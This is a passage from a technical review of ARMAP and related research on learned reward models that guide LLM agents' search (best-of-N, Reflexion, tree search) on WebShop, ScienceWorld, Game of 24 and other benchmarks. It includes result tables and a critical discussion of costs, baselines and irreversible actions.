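Best-of-N also takes a maximum, but only once, at the end. Tree search with a maximum uses the inflated values to decide where to search next as well. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the maximum for tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail check, such as code with tests, and the average where values are noisy. ARMAP uses the maximum with a learned score, the combination in which overestimates do the most damage.

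ARMAP's small search budget limits how often the planner can return to good actions. Chen and colleagues consider up to ten actions at each state and explore at most ten trajectories on WebShop and ScienceWorld. If the agent proposes ten different opening actions and the planner tries each once, it has no trajectories left to return to a good one.

### What search costs

Wei and colleagues suggest a simple estimate of computing cost. A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it processes, so the cost of a search is roughly

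2 × P(policy) × T(policy) + 2 × P(scorer) × T(scorer) + the cost of any programmed checks

where T is the number of tokens. ARMAP's 3-billion-parameter reward model costs about 4% as much per token as a 70-billion-parameter agent. Scoring ten finished attempts is therefore cheap, and nearly all the cost is in making them. The advantage mostly disappears with the smallest agent, which has 3.8 billion parameters, or when the planner asks for a new score after every action.

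The planners also differ in how much work the agent does. On a 10-step task, best-of-5 takes 50 actions, while beam search with both settings at 5 generates 250 candidate actions. Xia and colleagues report an average of 63.3 for beam search and 61.5 for best-of-5 over nine tasks, so the extra candidates helped fairly little on those tasks. Chen, White and colleagues found tree search at least 10 to 20 times slower than the two simpler planners they tested, mainly because of the simulations.

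Best-of-N can run its attempts at the same time, so ten may take little longer than one. Reflexion has to run its attempts in order because each criticism depends on the attempt before it.

### Environments that cannot branch

Best-of-N and Reflexion need a fresh start for each attempt. Beam search and tree search also need to return to the middle of an attempt and try something else. Returning to an earlier state is trivial in Game of 24, where the state is just the remaining numbers, but often difficult in real software.

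Zainullina and colleagues study agents that fix bugs inside a container, an isolated software environment. Saving and restoring a running container is unreliable because background processes may not survive. The planner can instead replay the earlier actions in a new container, but this repeats slow steps such as compiling, and the result may differ because programs depend on the clock and on the order in which processes run.

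In one-step lookahead, the agent proposes several next actions, a trained model predicts the eventual success of each, and the agent executes only the highest-scoring one. The rejected actions never run, so the agent doesn't have to undo them, but the model has to judge each action without seeing its result. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, lookahead raised one agent's success rate from 22.8% to 32.4%. Choosing among ten complete attempts instead raised it to 37.6%, and combining the two methods raised it to 44.1%.

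Starting over can work better than branching from a saved state, even when the whole state of the machine can be restored. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) saved complete snapshots of the machine while a coding agent worked, then started new agents from the promising ones. They compared this with fresh attempts, with a budget of a million tokens per run for each method. Fresh attempts succeeded in 17 of 25 runs, and branching succeeded in 6. The new agents received the saved machine state but not the earlier agent's understanding of it, and in one case an agent used about 190,000 tokens where a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. The new agents also tended to keep building on a wrong partial solution.

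The comparison covers five tasks and one inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The planner chose snapshots by simple signs of activity, such as file edits and test runs. A trained reward model might choose better, but it would have to recognise which unfinished states are worth continuing, as beam search also requires. Snapshots did help on a task built so that the agent's progress was stored in a database. Agents that started from the snapshot solved it in 4 of 5 runs, while agents that started fresh, or with only the saved code changes, never solved it.

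### Actions that cannot be undone

Every complete attempt on WebShop ends in a purchase. In a real shop, best-of-10 would buy ten products and then choose the best purchase. A planner for real use has to score the attempts before the purchase or delay irreversible actions during the search.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction into a tree search for websites. Before an action runs, simple rules flag it as potentially destructive if it presses Enter or clicks most kinds of button. Afterwards, the planner checks the network traffic. A request that only retrieves data is normally safe, while one that sends, changes or deletes data suggests a lasting change. After such a change, the planner discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new root of the tree, because trying to return to an earlier state could now lead to a different one. Only about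 37% of the flagged actions proved destructive, so the rules often delay harmless actions.

To return to an earlier page, the planner opens a second browser tab, goes to the nearest page with a stable address, and repeats the remaining steps from there. It compares each page with the stored copy and stops if they differ, leaving the original tab untouched.

On 155 WebArena tasks, adding basic tree search to an agent that already proposed several actions per step reduced its successes from 85 to 80. Handling destructive actions and adding stable return points left the total at 80. Successes rose to 91 when the planner also used an action's type and timing to choose the next action, and to 93 with the second tab. Differences of a few tasks could easily be chance, but the rise from 80 to 91 suggests that the score alone was a poor guide to the next action.

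Another approach is to make one attempt and check it carefully before the irreversible step. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), before the agent's code runs, a model lists specific ways the agent's latest claim could be false. It can then test these doubts with calls that only read from the shop, such as searching or viewing a product. For example, it could settle a doubt about the speaker's wattage before any money is spent. Unlike a model that scores a fixed trajectory, this one can also look up information that the agent never opened.

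### Planning in a simulated environment

If the real environment can't branch, a planner can search in a world model, which is a language model or ordinary program that predicts what the agent will observe after an action. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a common procedure in which the agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, a scorer rates the predictions, and the agent takes only the best-rated action in the real environment. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) extends this to whole plans. The agent uses simulated results to revise a series of calls to software tools, and makes the real calls only after the planner has selected a final plan.

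Some of these planners, including Reflexion, need a score whose absolute value is meaningful, not just a ranking. For example, the web agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) discards all the candidate actions and generates new ones if none reaches a confidence threshold.

Prediction errors add up over many steps, so long simulated plans are less reliable than short ones. *From Word to World* (2025) compares agents that act directly in a real environment with agents that plan in a simulated one and then replay the plan in the real one. On one set of tasks outside the simulator's training data, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 65.0% of the time when acting directly and 52.5% with replayed plans. GPT-5 did almost equally well both ways, at 71.6% and 71.0%.

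Shopping is particularly hard to simulate because, as *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out, a simulator of WebShop has to invent a plausible catalogue and keep every product's details consistent from page to page. A better reward model can't fix the problem of invented products. If the simulator invents a 6-watt speaker pair for $28, the reward model is right to give that purchase a high score, but the real shop may not sell it. A planner that picks the action with the highest score will tend to choose actions whose simulated outcomes are better than the real ones.

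Even an accurate simulator may not help an agent that has to decide for itself when to use it and how to interpret its predictions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models access to exact copies of environments such as a box-pushing puzzle and a navigation task. Most did worse on average with the copy than without it, but the GPT-5 models were an exception. Some models hardly ever used the simulator, and others misread its predictions. A planner with a separate scorer takes both decisions away from the agent, but it depends on the score.

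### Changing the target at run time

Because the reward model is separate from the agent, a user can change what the planner looks for without retraining either. Chen and colleagues try two new targets on WebShop:

R(x, h) − number of actions in h

R(x, h) − price of the product in h

The planner then picks the trajectory with the highest total. These results use Llama 70B as the agent. "Greedy" means a single attempt that always takes the most probable output, and "task reward" is WebShop's own score out of 100.

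| Planner and target | Actions | Price ($) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.6 | 102.4 | 50.4 |
| Best-of-N | 4.7 | 102.2 | 62.0 |
| Best-of-N, length penalty | 3.9 | 98.8 | 60.3 |
| Best-of-N, price penalty | 5.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| Tree search | 4.5 | 97.9 | 66.8 |
| Tree search, length penalty | 4.0 | 102.1 | 65.5 |
| Tree search, price penalty | 4.3 | 69.0 | 62.4 |

With tree search, the length penalty shortened each purchase by an average of half an action and lowered task reward by 1.3 points. The price penalty cut the average price by about 30% and lowered task reward by 4.4 points. Task reward stayed well above the greedy agent's in both cases, but the price penalty erased more than a quarter of tree search's gain over that agent.

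The formulas have no weight that sets how many points of score an action or a dollar is worth. Under the pairwise loss, a difference of 1 point means that the reward model gives the higher-scoring trajectory a 73% chance of being better. Subtracting the number of actions therefore gives the planner a fairly strong, but not absurd, preference for short attempts. If two trajectories differ by one action, the planner chooses the shorter one unless the reward model gives the longer one more than a 73% chance of being better.

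Subtracting a price in dollars has a much more extreme effect. Suppose the correct $28.36 speaker pair scores 1.2 and a $12 pair without Bluetooth scores −3. The reward model gives a 98.5% probability that the $28.36 pair is better, but the totals after subtracting price are −27.16 and −15, so the planner buys the wrong speakers. If Chen and colleagues used the formula exactly as printed, the planner would have chosen the cheapest product in almost every case. Task reward fell only modestly, so they may have rescaled the price or the score, or the cheapest product may often have been acceptable because the agent had searched for the right kind of product in every attempt.

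Anyone who reuses the method has to choose the weight on price. For example, subtracting 0.05 points per dollar makes $20 worth 1 point. The right weight depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, which retraining can change. That scale doesn't affect best-of-N when it uses the score alone, but it does when the target includes a price.

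## Controlled experiments on whether the learned score helps

ARMAP's main experiment compares agents that plan with a learned score against the same agents making a single attempt. Chen and colleagues used four open models from 2024 as agents: the 70-billion and 8-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, and Phi 3.5 mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They ran the largest in a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. In this experiment, the reward models learned from data that Llama 70B generated, so the smaller agents get some indirect help from a much larger model.

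### The main results

Each planner could explore at most 10 trajectories on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and 100 on Game of 24. The two baselines each made one attempt per task. The greedy agent always took the most probable output, and the sampled agent drew its output at random according to the model's probabilities.

In the table, WebShop results are average partial-credit scores out of 100, and Game of 24 results are the percentage of 100 hard puzzles that the agent solved. ScienceWorld has two sets of test tasks, "seen" and "unseen". The average counts each environment once.

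| Agent | Method | Average | WebShop | Game of 24 | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Sampled | 38.0 | 52.0 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 50.6 |
| | Greedy | 37.5 | 50.4 | 6.0 | 57.2 | 55.1 |
| | Reflexion | 43.5 | 56.5 | 16.0 | 59.0 | 56.7 |
| | Best-of-N | 46.1 | 62.0 | 19.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| | Tree search | 49.3 | 66.8 | 24.0 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama 8B | Sampled | 27.0 | 56.4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 20.6 |
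| | Greedy | 28.9 | 57.7 | 2.0 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| | Reflexion | 31.3 | 58.3 | 6.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |
| | Best-of-N | 34.1 | 59.3 | 11.0 | 35.7 | 28.1 |
| | Tree search | 32.6 | 60.2 | 9.0 | 32.5 | 24.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Sampled | 12.2 | 17.7 | 1.0 | 18.4 | 17.1 |
| | Greedy | 19.5 | 37.2 | 1.0 | 21.1 | 19.6 |
| | Reflexion | 25.6 | 54.1 | 2.0 | 21.7 | 19.7 |
| | Best-of-N | 26.4 | 54.4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 21.2 |
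| | Tree search | 29.6 | 58.2 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 23.4 |
| Phi 3.8B | Sampled | 15.2 | 34.7 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| | Greedy | 17.5 | 42.4 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| | Reflexion | 21.9 | 53.3 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| | Best-of-N | 26.5 | 52.1 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| | Tree search | 30.0 | 53.7 | 10.0 | 28.3 | 24.3 |

Tree search raised Llama 70B's average from 38.0 for a sampled attempt to 49.3, and Phi's from 15.2 to 30.0. Chen and colleagues write that their method "consistently outperforms" both baselines, and it did so in 46 of the 48 comparisons. The exceptions were Phi with Reflexion on the two ScienceWorld sets, where it scored slightly below a sampled attempt. Some of the 46 margins were tiny. Llama 70B with best-of-N beat the greedy agent by 0.1 points on the seen ScienceWorld tasks, as did Mistral with Reflexion on the unseen ones.

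Chen and colleagues give no error bars. Each point on Game of 24 is one puzzle, so Llama 70B's rise from 6 to 24 is much too large to be chance. The gap between 19 with best-of-N and 24 with tree search is only five puzzles and could easily be chance.

Tree search had the highest average for three of the four agents. Llama 8B had a higher average with best-of-N (34.1) than with tree search (32.6), mostly because of its ScienceWorld results. Reflexion had the lowest average of the three planners for every agent.

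Tree search helped Llama 70B much more on some tasks than on others. Compared with the greedy agent, it added 16.4 points on WebShop and 18 on Game of 24, but only about 1 point on each ScienceWorld set. Part of the WebShop gain may come from correcting a weakness that Llama 8B didn't have, since the 8B model scored 57.7 there with one greedy attempt and the 70B model scored 50.4.

### Whether weaker agents gain more

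Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models gain more on average, and suggest that this is because weak agents produce more bad attempts for the reward model to reject. The conclusion depends on the baseline. These are the average gains over the three planners:

| Agent | Gain over a sampled attempt | Gain over a greedy attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama 8B | 5.7 | 3.8 |
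| Mistral 7B | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Phi 3.8B | 10.9 | 8.6 |

Random sampling hurts the weakest agents badly. Mistral scores 37.2 on WebShop with greedy output but 17.7 with sampled output, so a comparison with sampling overstates the planner's benefit, because greedy output avoids that loss without a planner. Planning gave Llama 70B the largest gain over greedy output. Xia and colleagues, who trained a different reward model for agents, also report larger gains for stronger agents.

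Mistral's jump from 17.7 to 54.4 with best-of-N on WebShop may also come simply from picking attempts that end in a purchase, since all others score zero. Suppose Mistral's completed purchases score 55 on average, close to what the other small models get with planning. An overall average of 17.7 would then mean that only about a third of its attempts end in a purchase. Ten independent attempts would include at least one purchase 98% of the time, so a rule that picked any attempt with a purchase would score about 54. This is a guess, since Chen and colleagues don't report how many attempts ended in a purchase. The rule needs no reward model and would have been an easy baseline to run.

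### Household chores, medical cases and GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues also trained a reward model for ALFWorld and tested it on two sets of tasks, "std" and "dev". They don't name the agent used in the first test. For the second, they sampled five attempts per task from GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model from 2024. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Method | Unnamed agent, std | Unnamed agent, dev | GPT-4o, std | GPT-4o, dev |
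|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 13 | 14 | 74 | 88 |
| Greedy | 18 | 30 | 82 | 90 |
| Reflexion | 22 | 35 | – | – |
| Best-of-N | 30 | 45 | 84 | 95 |

The unnamed agent gained 12 points over its greedy baseline on the std set and 15 on the dev set, while GPT-4o gained only 2 and 5. The greedy and planner scores are all multiples of 2 on the std set and of 5 on the dev set, which would fit sets of 50 and 20 tasks. If those are the sizes, best-of-N helped GPT-4o complete one more task in each set than its greedy baseline.

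The reward model compares more favourably with random choice. Picking one of GPT-4o's five attempts at random would succeed as often as the average sampled attempt, and the reward model's choices beat that by about 10 and 7 points. The score therefore contained some useful information even about a strong agent, but it had little practical value because one greedy attempt did nearly as well with about a fifth of the computation.

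The paper's largest gain over a greedy attempt is on AgentClinic, a simulated clinic where the agent makes medical decisions. The success rate was 11.9% for a sampled attempt, 14.0% for a greedy one and 44.3% with best-of-N. A gain this large is possible in principle, because ten independent attempts that each had an 11.9% chance of success would include at least one success 72% of the time. But attempts at the same case are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that lacks a piece of knowledge will usually lack it on every attempt.

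The AgentClinic result deserves less weight than the main experiment. Chen and colleagues give almost no details of the test, such as which agent they used, how many attempts it made or how much training data the reward model had. Heaplax published ARMAP's adapters for the other four environments but not for AgentClinic, so anyone checking the result would first have to train a new reward model.

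### How much of the gain comes from the score

Planning adds more attempts and a score for choosing among them. A random choice among ten sampled attempts does no better on average than a single attempt, so best-of-N benefits from more attempts only if the score is informative. The gap between best-of-N and the sampled baseline is therefore a fair estimate of the score's value if Chen and colleagues used the same sampling settings for both, which they don't confirm. Averaged over the environments, the gap is 8.1 points for Llama 70B, 7.1 for Llama 8B, 14.2 for Mistral and 11.3 for Phi. This is the best evidence in the paper that the reward model learned something about success.

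Tree search is harder to interpret because it changes both the attempts and the choice among them. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the trained reward model with Llama 70B, prompted to read each trajectory and give it a score from 0 to 1. They tested this with Phi on the seen ScienceWorld tasks, where one sampled attempt scores 10.0.

| Scorer | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
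| Prompted Llama 70B | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| Trained VILA 3B | 20.0 | 28.3 |

The trained model did better than the judge with both planners, despite being much smaller. But the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of scorer. Switching from best-of-N to tree search added 10.5 points with the judge and 8.3 with the trained model. Switching from the judge to the trained model added 4.0 points with best-of-N and 1.8 with tree search. With tree search, the judge, which needed no reward training, achieved about nine tenths of the trained model's gain over a sampled attempt.

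The judge's scores also carry information, so this doesn't mean that search works without a good score. Chen and colleagues didn't run a tree search with random scores, which would have separated the effect of the search from the effect of the scores. The pattern may also be specific to Phi, since tree search did worse than best-of-N for Llama 8B on the same tasks.

The judge probably could have done better, too. Its prompt contains two worked examples, one of which Chen and colleagues print. In that example, an agent has to find a non-living thing and move it to a purple box. It focuses on a glass cup, but the simulator rejects its attempt to move the cup. The example's score for this failure is 0.75. A judge that imitates such examples will tend to give high scores to unfinished attempts. It may also give several attempts the same round number, and best-of-N then can't use the scores to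 choose between them. The comparison therefore shows that a small trained model can beat one hastily prompted model from 2024, but it is little evidence of how the trained model would compare with a carefully prompted judge or a current one.

### Training an agent on the same data

Chen and colleagues also trained an agent directly on the synthetic data. They fine-tuned VILA 3B, the model underneath their reward model, to imitate the successful trajectories in the training pairs. This agent scored 18.6 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks. In the same comparison, Phi scored 9.6 by itself, 20.0 with best-of-N and 28.3 with tree search. They conclude that learning to act is harder than learning to evaluate, which would support the premise of their method.

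The comparison isn't a fair test of that premise, because the fine-tuned agent made one attempt per task while the planners explored up to ten. It still nearly doubled Phi's greedy score and came within 1.4 points of best-of-N. Only tree search clearly beat it, and the judge experiment suggests that much of tree search's gain comes from the search itself, at least for Phi. The two systems also start from different models, and Chen and colleagues don't report how VILA performed before fine-tuning.

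A fairer test would have given the fine-tuned agent ten attempts and let the reward model choose among them. It would also have been more relevant in practice, because people can use the same data to fine-tune the agent and to train the reward model. The main advantage of a separate reward model is that it works with commercial agents whose weights users can't change.

### How good the reward model has to be

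Chen and colleagues repeated the ScienceWorld experiment with best-of-N, using several weaker or stronger reward models that differed in base model, training objective and amount of training data. Some were trained on a fifth of the data (about 810 pairs) or a twenty-fifth (about 160). They present the results mainly as evidence that the method is robust, but comparing the results with the single-attempt baselines suggests a different interpretation.

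| Reward model | Llama 70B, seen | Llama 70B, unseen | Phi, seen | Phi, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one sampled attempt | 53.9 | 50.6 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| None, one greedy attempt | 57.2 | 55.1 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| LLaVA 13B | 44.3 | 48.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| VILA 3B, yes-or-no training | 47.2 | 43.3 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| VILA 3B, 1/25 of the data | 50.6 | 47.7 | 13.9 | 11.7 |
| VILA 3B, 1/5 of the data | 52.1 | 50.0 | 17.9 | 14.2 |
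| VILA 3B, standard | 57.3 | 57.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| VILA 13B | 61.2 | 60.7 | 19.5 | 15.3 |

All six reward models in the table improve Phi's scores, but four of them lower Llama 70B's scores below those of a single sampled attempt. With LLaVA 13B, the planner scored 9.6 points lower on the seen tasks when it chose from ten attempts than when it made only one.

This is likely because the two agents fail in different ways. Many of Phi's attempts are probably hopeless, and a crude scorer can reject those. Llama 70B's attempts are more alike, and its failures look more like its successes. The synthetic failures in ARMAP's ScienceWorld data, such as connecting a painting to a kitchen, resemble a weak agent's mistakes much more than a strong agent's.

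That explains why a weak reward model might not help Llama 70B, but not why it does harm. Random errors would only pull best-of-N down to the level of a random choice. To fall well below that level, the reward model must make a systematic error, tending to score worse attempts higher. This error could come from ARMAP's training data. If some of its "successes" stop before the task is complete, as the printed trajectory about the jug does, a reward model could learn to favour short, tidy, unfinished attempts. A difference in sampling settings between best-of-N and the baseline could also cause some of the gap. The shortfall with a fifth of the data is small enough to be due to chance.

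*Position* (2026) reports a related problem in robotics. It tests three families of open reward models and finds that they fail as tasks become more complex, and it argues that reward models for robots need recordings of real bad behaviour. One of the three, ReWind, learns from synthetic failures much as ARMAP does. Its training target rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an expert's recording and stays at 0 for a damaged copy.

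In the remaining comparisons between rows, the reward model's base model mattered more than its size. VILA 13B added about 4 points for Llama 70B and 1.5 to 2 for Mistral, but slightly lowered the scores of Llama 8B and Phi. Chen and colleagues suggest that weaker agents are limited by their own ability, so a better scorer has no better options to choose from. LLaVA 13B, which is the same size as VILA 13B, did far worse with all four agents. The researchers attribute this gap to VILA's training on documents that mix images and text, which helps it interpret both. That can't be the whole explanation, because ScienceWorld consists entirely of text.

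### Pairwise or yes-or-no training

Chen and colleagues compared the pairwise objective with yes-or-no training on separate trajectories. They tested all four agents on the seen and unseen ScienceWorld tasks, using either best-of-N or Reflexion, and the pairwise objective scored higher in all 16 comparisons. Its largest margins were with Llama 70B and best-of-N, at 10.1 points on seen tasks and 13.7 on unseen tasks.

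The two trajectories in a pair share an instruction and often their opening actions, so training focuses on where they differ. With separate examples, the model can lower its loss by learning which instructions are easy or which rooms tend to appear in successes, but neither helps it choose among attempts at the same task. This plausibly explains the result, though Chen and colleagues don't test it.

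With Reflexion, the pairwise model was better by 1.0 to 3.9 points on the seen tasks. This is more surprising, because Reflexion uses a threshold and so ought to benefit from training that gives 0 and 1 a fixed meaning. The arbitrary offset in pairwise scores evidently did limited damage here. The separately tuned thresholds may be one reason, since they would compensate for any offset shared by all the instructions in an environment.

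### The source of the data, and images

Chen and colleagues tested whether ARMAP just passes knowledge from Llama 70B to smaller agents. They generated the ScienceWorld data with each of the four models in turn, then used the resulting reward models with Llama 8B and best-of-N.

| Model that generated the data | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, greedy attempt | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Llama 70B | 35.7 | 28.1 |
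| Phi 3.8B | 34.7 | 26.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.7 | 26.5 |
| Llama 8B | 32.2 | 24.7 |

With data from Phi, the smallest generator, the method scored within about a point of its result with the largest. This is good evidence that the method doesn't need a much stronger model to write its data. Phi scores only about 10 on these tasks as an agent, so a model that mostly fails at a task can still produce useful examples for judging it. This is possible because the method rewrites the instruction to fit the attempt.

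The result is weaker when Llama 8B both generates the training data and acts as the agent. Best-of-N beat its greedy attempt by 2.3 and 0.9 points, a small gain for ten attempts. It is unclear why Llama 8B generated the least useful data of the four generators, when it is a much better agent than Phi, but the differences among the three small ones may be mostly noise.

For WebShop, Chen and colleagues trained a second reward model without the screenshots and tested it with Llama 70B and Mistral. Removing the images lowered the score by 0.4 or 0.5 points in three of the four comparisons and by 3.1 points in the fourth, Mistral with best-of-N. They describe visual information as important for WebShop, but since most of the drops were so small, the page's text seems to contain nearly everything the reward model uses. This is plausible for conditions such as wattage and price, but less so for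 a request that depends on how a product looks.

### What the experiment leaves out

The most useful missing number is how often at least one of the ten attempts succeeded, which sets the ceiling for best-of-N. Chen and colleagues could have measured it by using the environments' programmed checkers to pick the best of the same ten attempts. Llama 70B scored 62.0 on WebShop with best-of-N. That is excellent if a perfect choice would have scored 70, but if it would have scored 90, the reward model is missing most of the available gain.

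Later papers treat this as a standard measurement. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a best-of-N baseline on WebShop that picks the attempt with the highest environment reward. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that may retry a failed task once and submits whichever attempt its own evaluators score higher. The agent does worse than it would if it always submitted the attempt with the higher true reward, and the paper attributes the remaining room for improvement to the selector. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) likewise argues that extra attempts could improve results substantially, but only with a reliable selector.

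On Game of 24, a perfect scorer would probably do far better than ARMAP's learned score. Llama 70B solves 9.6% of the puzzles with one sampled attempt. If it could solve even half of them at least once in 100 attempts, a perfect scorer choosing among those attempts would more than double the 24% that tree search achieved. ARMAP's result is useful for studying learned scores, but nobody would solve the puzzles this way, because a simple program can check the answers.

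Chen and colleagues also report results for only one limit on the number of attempts in each environment. Results for limits from one to ten would have shown whether the gains kept growing, levelled off, or started to reverse as the planner found more attempts whose scores were too high.

Another gap concerns compute. Assuming two arithmetic operations per parameter per token and attempts of equal length, ten attempts by Llama 8B plus scoring use about 1.6 times as much compute as one attempt by Llama 70B. On the seen ScienceWorld tasks, Llama 8B scores 35.7 with ten attempts and Llama 70B scores 57.2 with one, so someone who could run either model would do much better to use the larger one once. On WebShop, Llama 8B is the better choice, but it was already ahead with one attempt.

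On WebShop, best-of-N used an earlier training checkpoint of the scorer than the other two planners did, so part of the difference between planners could come from the scorer. Chen and colleagues also limited trajectories to ten actions, which may have made long tasks impossible for every method and hidden some of the benefit of planning.

Finally, the WebShop figures are partial-credit scores, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many purchases were fully correct. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) treats the two measures separately. An agent that made a mistake like the 20-watt speaker purchase on every task would score 66.7, almost exactly Llama 70B's 66.8 with tree search, without making a single fully correct purchase. Real agents get some purchases fully right, so their success rate is well above zero, but it can be much lower than their score. In *From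 Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent scored 58.1 on WebShop but fully succeeded only 28.8% of the time.

### Later comparisons

No later paper appears to have repeated ARMAP's main experiment or used ARMAP as a baseline, so the evidence for its gains still comes from a single research group. Xia and colleagues tested their reward model on WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld in the same month that ARMAP appeared, but compared it with eight specialised agents, none of them ARMAP.

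In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) cite ARMAP but compare their method with a generic outcome reward model. That model learned from attempts that the environment had scored, so its labels should be more reliable than ARMAP's. They used it in beam search on 100 WebShop instructions and measured full success.

| Agent | One greedy attempt | Beam search, 2 × 2 | Beam search, 4 × 4 | Beam search, 8 × 8 |
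|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.5 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |

The settings give the number of partial trajectories the planner keeps and the number of next actions it considers for each. For the smaller agent, searching with the outcome score did worse than not searching, and a wider search did worse still. The larger agent gained up to 13 points. Beam search is an especially hard test for a model that has learned only from finished attempts, because the model has to score unfinished ones. ARMAP avoids this problem by scoring complete trajectories, but the result shows that one good setting doesn't establish that more search will help.

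### How strong current agents are

ARMAP's scores now look low because agents have improved so much on these environments. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published results from training Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from 2024, with reinforcement learning on success signals from the environments.

| Agent | ALFWorld success | ScienceWorld score | ScienceWorld success | WebShop score | WebShop success |
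|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 14.8 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 26.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.0 | 54.3 | 45.4 | 31.8 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 60.3 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 42.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 97.4 | 86.7 | 66.5 | 92.7 | 83.8 |

The trained agent scores 92.7 on WebShop, compared with 66.8 in ARMAP for Llama 70B exploring up to ten trajectories. Its 83.8% success rate is also well above the 59.6% that Yao and colleagues measured for human experts, though the instructions may differ.

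Training of this kind needs a programmed reward, which ARMAP was designed to do without. The comparison shows how much a reliable reward helps when one exists, but learned rewards may still be useful where there is none. It also means that a planner has little room to improve the best agents on WebShop and ALFWorld.

Scores from different papers are a poor basis for finer comparisons. GPT-4o completes 48.0% of ALFWorld tasks in Liu and colleagues' results, but 82% and 90% with greedy output in ARMAP's. Differences in prompts, task sets and step limits can all produce gaps like this. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) also tests GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a simple prompt to do some reasoning before each action, but only as reference points. Both models are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current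 commercial agents can do.

Newer agents can still gain from a predicted score on harder tasks. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 with best-of-N in a simulated environment. A model predicts the result of each action and scores the finished attempts. Only the highest-scoring attempt runs in the real environment. The figures are success rates in the real environment, in percent. The first benchmark is τ-bench, where the agent handles customer-service requests, and the second is AppWorld, where it operates everyday apps.

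| Attempts | τ-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| 2 | 65.9 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| 8 | 75.6 | 62.4 |
| 16 | 78.7 | 65.3 |

Success rises with every doubling of the number of attempts, up to 16. On τ-bench, half of the total gain comes from the second attempt. The quality of the simulation also matters. When the simulator couldn't run Python code to work out its predictions, the success rates at 16 attempts were 72.0% and 60.2%.

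## Scoring each step with labels from further attempts

Beam search has to score unfinished attempts, and a reward model trained only on finished ones can do this very badly. One remedy, which Math-Shepherd introduced for mathematics, is to label each step with the share of continuations from it that succeed. No person has to judge the step, but the outcome of each continuation still has to be checked. Most of these methods check it with the environment's programmed reward, so they depend on human work that ARMAP's synthetic pairs are meant to avoid. However, the labels come from what agents did and are as accurate as the check.

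### What a continuation measures

Suppose an agent shopping for the 6-watt speakers has just searched for "4 ohm soundbar speaker". From that point it finishes the purchase eight separate times, and three of the purchases are correct. The label for the search is 3/8, or 0.375.

Reinforcement learning has standard names for the quantities involved. If s is the record so far and a is the next action, then:

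- The **action value** Q(s, a) is the expected final reward if the agent takes action a and then carries on as usual.
- The **state value** V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how likely it is to take each one.
- The **advantage** is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The label 0.375 is an estimate of Q. Suppose the agent would make this search 60% of the time and otherwise search for "speaker", which led to a correct purchase in one continuation out of eight. The state value is then 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.275, which gives the first search an advantage of 0.10 and the second −0.15.

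Ranking actions by Q or by A gives the same order at any one state, because the two differ only by V(s), but the order can differ when the actions come from different states. A careless click near the end of a good attempt may have a higher Q than an excellent first search, despite its lower A, because the attempt was already likely to succeed.

Eight continuations give a rough estimate of the true success rate. If three of the eight succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 76%. More continuations narrow the interval but require many more actions. In an attempt of 10 actions, running 16 continuations from each of the first nine steps would take another 720 actions if they all ended at the tenth step.

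The environment also has to return to each of those steps. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that irreversible actions can prevent this.

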